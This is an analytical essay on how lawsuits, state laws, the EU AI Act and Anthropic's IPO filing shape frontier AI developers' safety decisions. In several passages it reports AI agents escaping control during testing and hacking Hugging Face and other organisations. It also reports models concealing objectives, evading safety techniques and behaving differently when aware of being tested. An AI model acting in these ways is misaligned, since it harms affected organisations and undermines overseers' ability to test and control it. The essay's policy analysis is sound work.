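IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the suit makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Both claims rest on general laws that apply to ordinary businesses. A breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an unlawful practice, but the state doesn't need to prove such a breach to argue that OpenAI misled the public.

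Under the older laws, a prosecutor doesn't have to show a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and stronger remedies are available. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A court order about how the company contains its models during testing would affect a safety decision much more directly than a fine under SB 53.

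The state is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would cost a defendant $200,000, while a million misled users would cost it $2.5 billion. A developer's lawyers can't rule out the larger figure, and that uncertainty may influence them more than SB 53's known maximum.

SB 53 could strengthen such cases by making developers publish claims about their safety practices, which a prosecutor can then compare with what happened. But there is little sign that the act's reporting system led to this case. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Incident reports under SB 53 go to the Office of Emergency Services, so OpenAI probably disclosed this number in the investigation. Bonta announced that investigation in September and later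 served a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents and risks.

Officials elsewhere have also put pressure on OpenAI without using SB 53. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. OpenAI would therefore have faced serious legal pressure after the attack even without SB 53.

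Other developers have reason to watch the case. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI. A developer that expects similar scrutiny might improve its testing before anyone sues it, but it might also keep fewer written records.

### Who verifies

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, gives a more sympathetic account of SB 53's purpose. It argues that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they regulate too early, but leave people exposed if they wait. It presents SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later laws will need. On this account, the law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and relies on government to check their claims.

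SB 53 looks better as a way to gather evidence than as a deterrent. Officials can learn something about how a company thinks from even a vague framework, and a false quarterly summary becomes dangerous to the company if an employee or a later investigation contradicts it.

However, the act relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. It doesn't require an independent audit or authorise inspectors to enter a company or test a model. Officials mostly receive what the developer sends them. They can learn more from whistleblowers, or from a subpoena like the one Bonta served, but by then they usually have some reason to be suspicious.

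The Carnegie report treats much of this as unfinished. It recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also identifies choices that officials must make early, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

How much detail a framework must contain could matter most for developers' behaviour. The $1 million penalty applies to a developer that fails to publish a "compliant" framework, so the attorney general could argue that a sufficiently vague one doesn't comply. If a court agreed, companies could no longer escape their duties by promising little. If officials accept even vague frameworks, the cautious developer in the earlier example will still face more legal risk than its rival that promises to test "as appropriate."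 German privacy regulators had a similar problem with the requirement for "clear and plain language," and the better-funded ones seem to have got companies to do more to meet it.

The report discloses that, since working on it, one writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves may help explain why the report focuses more on making the existing approach work than on whether companies should write their own rules at all.

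### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Kodama and Chen add that it requires more detailed frameworks, which would make it harder to comply with a document as thin as Anthropic's compliance framework appears to be. Since developers sell the same models in both states, they will probably build their reporting systems around the shorter deadline.

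RAISE also requires developers to register with the state, so officials don't have to work out which companies the law covers. It sets higher penalties for repeat violations, which are meant to deter companies willing to pay the first fine, but these apply only if the state catches a company twice.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification. It will require annual audits from 2028, so a developer will have to expect an outsider to look for the missing test every year. This raises the probability of detection in the earlier calculation without relying on an employee to risk her career.

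Gallagher objects that an audit can only be as demanding as the standard the auditor applies. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass. She prefers the American accounting model, in which an expert nonprofit body writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision and companies can't choose their own. Dean Ball, a policy analyst she cites for the opposing view, thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards, and he considers SB 53's flexibility a strength.

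Congress could make the disagreement irrelevant for a while by overriding state AI laws, as the White House recommended in March 2026. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. According to Gallagher, the White House proposals contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification to replace the state laws' requirements. A developer deciding how much to spend preparing for the Illinois audits has to consider the chance that they will never take place.

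## The EU AI Act and the companies that build on frontier models

Congress might override the state laws, but it can't change the EU AI Act. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Unlike SB 53, the Act also lets officials test a model themselves and take it off the market.

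### Duties that don't depend on promises

Under the EU AI Act, a provider is a company that puts a model on the market. Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

Providers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm. The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, can designate other models (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026, *Studying AI Act Mentions*). The threshold is a tenth of California's and has no revenue condition, so a start-up with one very large model has the same duties as Google.

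These providers must evaluate their models, including by having testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect their models from cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists the dangers the Commission expects them to address, including chemical, biological and nuclear disasters, cyberattacks, manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, and models escaping human control.

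The AI Act requires a developer to assess and reduce the risks whatever its safety framework contains, whereas under SB 53 a developer can limit its duties by promising little in that framework. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough, but developers can consult the Code of Practice.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the code, and the EU published it in July 2025. It is voluntary, and companies can use it to show they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

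Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, complaining that other parts of the rules would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. The Act still applies to both companies, and a provider that doesn't follow the code has to show in some other way that it complies.

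xAI's choice suggests that the copyright rules worried it more than the safety rules did. That could mean it already took safety seriously, or that it expected the safety chapter to cost little. The second explanation is easier to believe given how few people reportedly worked on Grok's safety in 2025. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company has made any safety decision.

### Eleven days of revenue

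The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and order a provider to correct problems. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million.

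Anthropic's reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 gives an idea of what 3% means for a frontier developer. If the second half brings in only the same amount, its revenue for the year will be $32.6 billion, and the maximum fine on that basis is:

3% × $32.6 billion = $978 million

That is about eleven days of revenue, compared with sixteen minutes for the maximum fine under SB 53. A developer of this size that could save $40 million by skipping six weeks of tests should therefore run the tests if it sees more than a 4% chance of the maximum EU fine.

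But regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. The GDPR fines from 2019 that Ford and colleagues studied averaged about 0.15% of revenue. At that rate, this developer would be fined $49 million, and skipping the tests would cost less on average unless the chance of a fine was above 82%. The AI Act's sanctions could have a strong or weak effect, depending on how the Commission uses them.

The market-access channel is stronger than Italy's was in 2023, because a restriction could cover all 27 EU countries at once. But a developer may doubt that the Commission would take such a drastic step. Many European companies depend on American models, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

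The AI Office is gaining 38 staff to monitor AI companies, reserves the right to interview their employees, and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself. If these environments work, a developer that skips a test will have to consider that officials might run it. Thirty-eight people are still very few to supervise an industry that includes OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies.

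### The first demands for information

In late August 2026, less than a month after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training content or joined informal talks about compliance.

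The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. In October its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

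OpenAI and Anthropic each received two requests, and the Commission had their replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. In early December, Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal investigations of both companies to open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the replies.

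Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts some research and development before a model goes on the market, and the attacks happened during tests. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from developing them, and Bloomberg's sources think the attacks could count as a failure to do so.

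If the exemption covers internal testing, a company can face a fine of nearly $1 billion for mishandling a model it sells, but not for losing control of a more capable one that it hasn't released. Developers would then have less legal reason to be careful before release, when their safeguards may be unfinished.

The Act may already have affected whom the companies tell first about incidents. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies reported their incidents to the Commission before making them public. They may have done so because of the duty to report serious incidents, or because they were about to publish embarrassing news and wanted to warn a regulator that will be able to fine them within days. An earlier warning helps officials, but it doesn't change how a developer contains its agents.

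Developers have given the Act little credit for their safety practices. When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign the code, it described transparency, safety and accountability as values it had long championed. This may be true, but it makes later improvements hard to attribute to the law.

### Models that Europeans couldn't get

Several companies have delayed or withheld AI products in the EU and blamed regulation, though often not the AI Act. In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of Bard, its first chatbot, after Ireland's data protection authority said it had received too little information about privacy. Google launched it there a month later. In 2024, Apple held back its AI features for iPhones in the EU and blamed a competition law that requires it to open its systems to rivals. Apple had a commercial reason to oppose that law, so its explanation may have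 been partly lobbying.

Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty, and *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) connects the decision with a policy environment shaped by the AI Act. But privacy law is the more likely cause, because Meta announced the decision in July 2024, more than a year before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied and a month after privacy regulators had led it to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public posts. OpenAI and Google continued to offer advanced models in Europe under the same laws, so the rules didn't make a release impossible. They may have been a bigger obstacle for Meta because it wanted to train on its own users' posts.

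Meta's later licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 denied rights to companies based in the EU but let Europeans use products that others had built on those models. European consumers could therefore still be exposed to whatever risks the models posed, even though European developers had lost a supplier. Meta didn't present the restriction as a safety measure, and it would have made little sense as one.

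The clearest case of a company crediting the AI Act with a decision about a model is the withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two versions of an image generator. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a post on Hugging Face announcing the withdrawal, partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. The company also gave a commercial reason, which was to tidy up the range of models on offer. Withdrawing a model is a safety decision under the definition used here, but these versions dated from 2022 and had newer replacements, so the company probably gave up very little.

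Access can also be limited for reasons unrelated to European law. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the EU access to its cybersecurity model, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access to its models, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. The Commission mentioned no legal obstacle. A developer may limit access to a model that is good at hacking because it is dangerous, which delays access for almost everyone, including Europeans.

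### What downstream companies receive

Thousands of companies sell products built on a few frontier models. The Act makes the model's provider supply some information to them, but the most sensitive documents go elsewhere:

| What the provider must produce | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation of how it built and tested the model | The AI Office, on request |
| Information on the model's capabilities, limits and integration | Downstream companies |
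| Summary of the training content | The public |
| Reports of serious incidents, if the model has systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

A company that makes hospital software can therefore learn what the model is for, what inputs it accepts and where it tends to fail. The Act doesn't clearly entitle the company to the results of the provider's tests for bioweapons risks or loss of control, so it has to ask for them in the contract if it wants them.

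A company that builds on a free, open-source model may receive even less information, because providers of such models do not have to supply the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training.

Article 25 of the Act also requires a company that makes a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. The agreement must specify what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. A frontier developer whose model goes into the system is one of these suppliers. But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

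Until then, bargaining power matters more. Under the GDPR, large companies could impose privacy terms on many small suppliers, but in AI the supplier is often much larger than its customers. Frontier developers usually sell access on standard terms that require customers to obey the law and avoid forbidden uses. A start-up that asks for the safety tests may get only a link to the usage policy, while a bank or a government is in a better position to insist on seeing them.

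### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a supplier may do less on safety when lawmakers regulate only the downstream company, even though lawmakers may expect that company to pass the pressure up to its supplier.

Their model has two main players. The generalist makes a general-purpose AI model, and the specialist adapts it for a field such as medicine. They act in a fixed order:

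1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist's model, the finished product, both or neither.
2. The generalist decides how much to invest in performance and safety, or abstains.
3. The specialist sees what the generalist has done and adds performance, safety or both, or abstains.
4. They sell the product and split the revenue in a fixed proportion.

Customers pay more for a safer product, so both companies have some reason to invest in safety even if no law requires it. But each further improvement costs more than the last.

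In the paper's simplest example, the companies split the revenue equally, and investing in safety doesn't affect the cost of performance. Each company's profit from safety is then:

generalist: ½(g + s) − g²

specialist: ½(g + s) − s²

The generalist provides safety g and the specialist adds s, so the finished product has a safety level of g + s. Every extra unit of safety earns each company half a unit of revenue. Without regulation, each company invests 0.25, because any further safety would cost it more than it earned. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5.

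Suppose a regulator now requires finished products to reach a safety level of 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The generalist realises that the specialist can't sell anything below 0.4 and will have to make up any shortfall. If the generalist invests nothing in safety, the specialist has to provide all 0.4. The generalist receives less revenue but has no safety costs, and its profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.20. The requirement therefore lowers the product's safety by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4.

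Without the rule, this strategy would fail, because the specialist would add only its usual 0.25 and the generalist's profit would drop to 0.125. The rule makes the strategy work by guaranteeing that someone else will make up the shortfall.

The formulas give these results for different rules:

| Minimum for the generalist | Minimum for the finished product | Safety of the finished product | Generalist's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
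|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a minimum safety level that applies only to the finished product makes the product less safe if it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. A higher minimum makes the product safer, but the specialist pays for all of the safety. At 0.7, the specialist loses money on safety and stays in business only because it profits from performance. Above 0.75, it would drop out unless the generalist contributed more.

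Strong rules for both companies do better. At minimums of 0.5 and 1.0, the product is twice as safe as it would be without regulation, and both companies earn more. They would have liked this arrangement without regulation too, but they couldn't have trusted each other to keep to it, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work and receives only half of the revenue that work brings in. If the generalist invested 0.5 because the specialist had promised to do its share, the specialist would do best to break the promise and add only 0.25. The generalist can foresee this, so it never invests the 0.5. Legal minimums for both companies let each rely on the other's investment.

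Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule backfires whenever costs follow this general pattern and both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation. Their proof sets the minimum just below the level of safety the finished product would have had without the rule. (The printed theorem sets it just below the generalist's own investment, apparently by mistake, since a minimum of 0.25 would change nothing in the example.) They also simulated nearly 50,000 games with different rules and revenue shares. Letting the companies negotiate their shares after learning the rules did not always prevent backfiring.

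### The assumptions behind the result

The result depends on customers paying for safety. If they didn't, neither company would invest in it unless a law required it, and no rule could make the product less safe than it already was. This matters for catastrophic risks because a hospital will pay for software that makes fewer dosing mistakes, but it gains little if the underlying model also refuses to help a stranger design a virus.

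The specialist must also be able to do the safety work that the generalist leaves out. A medical software company can test doses and add warnings, but it probably can't remove dangerous knowledge of biology from a model it can access only over the internet. If the generalist neglected that work, a rule for hospital software wouldn't lead anyone else to do it.

Laufer and colleagues assume that the specialist can add safety but never reduce it, though they acknowledge that adapting a real AI model for a particular use can weaken its safeguards. They also assume that the regulator can measure safety as a single number and will punish any shortfall severely. Real regulators must judge many kinds of safety with limited staff, and a company may meet the minimum only on paper. The analysis also leaves out competition among generalists. A specialist that could choose between three suppliers might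 refuse the one that left it all the safety work.

These assumptions make the model a warning about how to design a law rather than a prediction about any existing one. The AI Act seems to avoid the worst design, because it regulated general-purpose models first and will apply its high-risk rules to many downstream products later. In the model, a rule for the generalist alone never backfires. But if the Commission enforced the upstream duties weakly and the downstream ones strictly, developers could have a reason to leave safety work to their customers.

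### Little sign of compliance on Hugging Face

A model's provider can help downstream companies comply only if it writes the documentation. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked for signs of this by searching about 4.2 million Hugging Face cards for mentions of the AI Act. Cards are the pages where owners describe the models, datasets and small applications they have uploaded. The search covered items created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers.

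Two researchers removed false matches, leaving only 1,394 model cards that mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. Most of the mentions were short statements that the model's owner complied or that someone else was responsible. Some owners told European users that the Act applied to their use of the model, which passes on a duty but gives users little help in meeting it.

Nine cards included a claim that the Act, or part of it, didn't apply. One owner relied on a computing threshold that appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Users discussed alleged violations in 15 threads, but one person started ten of them, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three.

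The count is limited evidence about compliance, because a company can publish everything the Act requires without naming the Act, and many small models on Hugging Face have few duties under it. The researchers searched only public pages in English. The most capable models of OpenAI and Anthropic can't be downloaded from Hugging Face, so the study provides almost no evidence about frontier developers. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues accept that a missing mention doesn't prove a violation, but they still think the documentation is inadequate.

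An earlier study they cite scored 100 model cards against the Act's documentation requirements for high-risk systems. It found that the cards usually included technical details but largely lacked safety information. A downstream company reading such a card could get the model working without learning how it might fail.

Small companies can use free online tools meant to identify their duties under the Act, but these may mislead them. Tao and colleagues examined 12 such tools and collected 48 reports from eight of them. The reports often failed to establish the company's role under the Act, which matters because a provider has different duties from a company that only uses an AI system. The tools covered risk categories fairly consistently but were weaker on data governance and cybersecurity. One of the tools received an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

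## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus

Anthropic had to describe the dangers of its best models at length when it sold shares to the public. It did so in its prospectus, which is part of the S-1, the registration statement a company files with the SEC before its first public share sale. The prospectus covers the company's business, finances, management and risks. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of the S-1, and it made the filing public on 26 October.

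Anthropic earns almost all of its revenue from AI models, whereas the nine companies whose privacy warnings Wong and colleagues studied also sold many other things. Anthropic's S-1 is therefore more direct evidence of how a frontier developer presents safety to investors.

Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Chakravorti's (2026) *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* puts them at about 30% of the text.

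### Warnings in every channel

Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, a risk that belongs to the sanction channel. Customers might sue even if they had set up and supervised the AI agent themselves. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* lists bodily injury, property damage and the release of hazardous substances among the possible harms.

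Anthropic doubted that any "single insurer" could cover a catastrophic incident, and thought the whole insurance industry might not be able to either, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A year earlier, Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits because insurers wouldn't fully cover AI risks.

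An insurer that covers a factory may inspect it and charge more if the sprinklers don't work. If nobody will insure against an AI catastrophe, developers can't get lower premiums by testing more carefully, and the partner channel has one less way to reward safety.

The reputation warning also covers accidents at other companies. Anthropic wrote that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models hadn't caused it. DoorDash raised the same concern about privacy. A developer that believes this has a business reason to want rules that bind its rivals, because its own caution can't fully protect its reputation.

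The practice channel appears in a passage about abilities that emerge unexpectedly in training. Anthropic says it may discover these abilities only after release and might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense." The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes this warning.

The newest models would be the most expensive to withdraw. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, and 80% of that would be $72 million. Some customers would switch to an older model, but even one day without the new ones would probably cost Anthropic far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million.

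This gives Anthropic a strong reason to test a model thoroughly before releasing it, and an equally strong reason after release to decide that a newly discovered problem isn't serious enough to withdraw the model.

### Partners who want more models

Two customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and The New Republic says they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. Either is large enough to insist on seeing safety tests or on getting the next model sooner.

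SpaceX supplies Anthropic with computing power and competes with it through xAI, which SpaceX owns. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for that computing power over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Google and Amazon are shareholders, suppliers and resellers. All these companies can make money when Anthropic trains and sells more, so they seem unlikely to press it to slow down.

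Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers may influence its decisions more than what its partners say. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that, by the amended S-1 of 2 November, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion was due within 12 months. Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts, but Yeni Şafak reports that it must pay at least $417 billion regardless of business conditions. If Anthropic held back a model for six months, it would lose revenue and still have to pay most of its suppliers' bills.

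### When the government objects to a safeguard

The political action Anthropic warns about had already happened. The company had refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk to national security.

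*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation whatever the outcome, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

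Here a government used the market-access channel against a company for restricting what its models could do. Arguments for safety rules usually present this channel as a way to make careless companies behave, but another developer watching this dispute might reasonably decide to have fewer restrictions.

In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

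The June withdrawal is the best evidence in the filing that an official order can change who has access to a frontier model, because it had already happened and customers could see that the models were gone. The order concerned exports, but American customers lost access too, presumably because Anthropic couldn't quickly separate them from everyone else. Italy's order had similarly led OpenAI to make changes outside Italy. However, the withdrawal doesn't show that the order made anyone safer.

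### Safety that customers will and won't pay for

In the confidential draft, Anthropic said it believed "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI, according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*. In the public filing, it warned that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints."

Both statements can be true because customers, like the hospital in the earlier example, will pay for safety that protects them but have little reason to pay for safety that protects strangers. The market can therefore reward a lot of safety work while penalising precautions against catastrophe.

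Investors have little information about the size of either effect. In its draft, Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive" with unclear returns but didn't disclose how much it spent on that work, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company has separately said that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. One week is thin evidence, and the figure excludes salaries and sales lost to delays. The lost sales may be the largest cost.

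Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is trying to sound like a normal company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he says the company downplays both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, later delays may unpleasantly surprise investors.

He also says that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. But the company also describes this plan as a danger. Flaws in one model could pass to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate," and new models could arrive faster than the company can evaluate them. An investor who wants the plan to succeed quickly therefore wants Anthropic to rush work that it says could get out of control.

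### How Anthropic describes a catastrophe

Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Few if any other companies have suggested to investors that their products could lead to human extinction.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. In an example quoted by IBTimes UK, the company attributes such concerns to people "within our organization" and to outside researchers, regulators and others. Investors can learn from this wording that some people are worried, but not how worried the company's leaders are. Nolan reports that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and the filing's language is mild if he still believes that.

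Anthropic's more technical admissions are also more informative. Its models do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, so a model that misbehaves could undermine the work meant to make it safe. Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic says its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result." In the draft, it called models' awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety."

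These passages matter for regulation because SB 53 relies on developers' own tests, and the EU still largely does too. An official who receives a reassuring summary from Anthropic now also has the company's written statement that its tests may miss problems.

### Whose losses count

Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, complains that the harms in the prospectus appear only "as they might become a cost to Anthropic." The company does mention harm to others, such as minors seeing harmful content, possible effects on mental health, and concentrations of power that could "harm society." But because the prospectus is about losses to shareholders, it doesn't show how large those other losses could be or who would pay for them.

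The prospectus focuses on risks to investors largely because the SEC's form asks for them. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic also file a "Public Risk Statement" about the risks to everyone else. Anthropic would have to disclose who checks the AI's work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. That could be more useful than another list of dangers, because a regulator or journalist could find out whether the checkers exist.

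His examples are weaker than his proposal. They include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on software, but he doesn't connect either case with Anthropic's models. The cases show what a public statement might cover, not that Anthropic left out harm it had caused.

### What directors can do at shareholders' expense

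Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors of an ordinary company would normally defend delaying a profitable model as good for shareholders in the long run, but Anthropic's directors can also defend it as good for other people.

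The law mostly leaves the balance to directors' discretion, and only shareholders can sue over how they strike it. A member of the public who thinks Anthropic released a model too early can't sue the company under this duty. Delaware also requires periodic reports on how the company has served those it affects, and Chakravorti says Anthropic's reports describe effort rather than results.

Public shareholders who dislike a decision, such as a six-week delay, can sell their shares, but they can't vote out the directors to make the company put profit first. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to keep the company to its mission, holds another that elects four of the seven directors.

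The same arrangement protects the founders if they decide to hurry. Mowshowitz says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders leave. He considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Anthropic's safety decisions therefore depend heavily on what its seven founders want.

Those seven people also need money to meet Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion in November, which together cover about 27% of that total. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders, and none of them has to keep providing money if Anthropic delays its best products.

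### Other companies' warnings

When SpaceX went public in June, risk factors took up about 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus (14%), compared with about 80 of 261 (31%) in Anthropic's draft. SpaceX launches rockets and owns the developer of Grok, so it is unlikely to have had only half as much risk to disclose. But a longer section may also contain more boilerplate and be harder to understand.

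The 2025 study *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously* examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Many companies described the risk in generic terms or said little about what they were doing to reduce it.

Like most of these companies, Anthropic writes about lawsuits and competitors, but it also describes specific ways its technology could fail, such as a model that hides its objectives. This is partly because AI is nearly its whole business, so it has more to explain than a company that only uses AI, such as a supermarket with a chatbot.

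### Whether the warnings bind anyone

Warning in a risk factor that its safeguards may fail doesn't oblige Anthropic to improve them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors' money to build ever more autonomous AI, even though it admits that safety may not keep up. Chakravorti thinks investors hoping for huge returns will invest regardless of the warnings.

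The State of AI, a commentary site, takes the warnings more seriously. It argues that talking about existential risk used to have little downside for Anthropic and helped it stand out from rivals, but that a risk factor is a legal statement that the company can be held liable for.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

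Suppose Anthropic had falsely claimed in its S-1 to run a certain safety test, and the shares fell from the offering price of $83 to $73 when the truth came out. On the 980 million shares in the offering, buyers would have lost:

980 million × $10 = $9.8 billion

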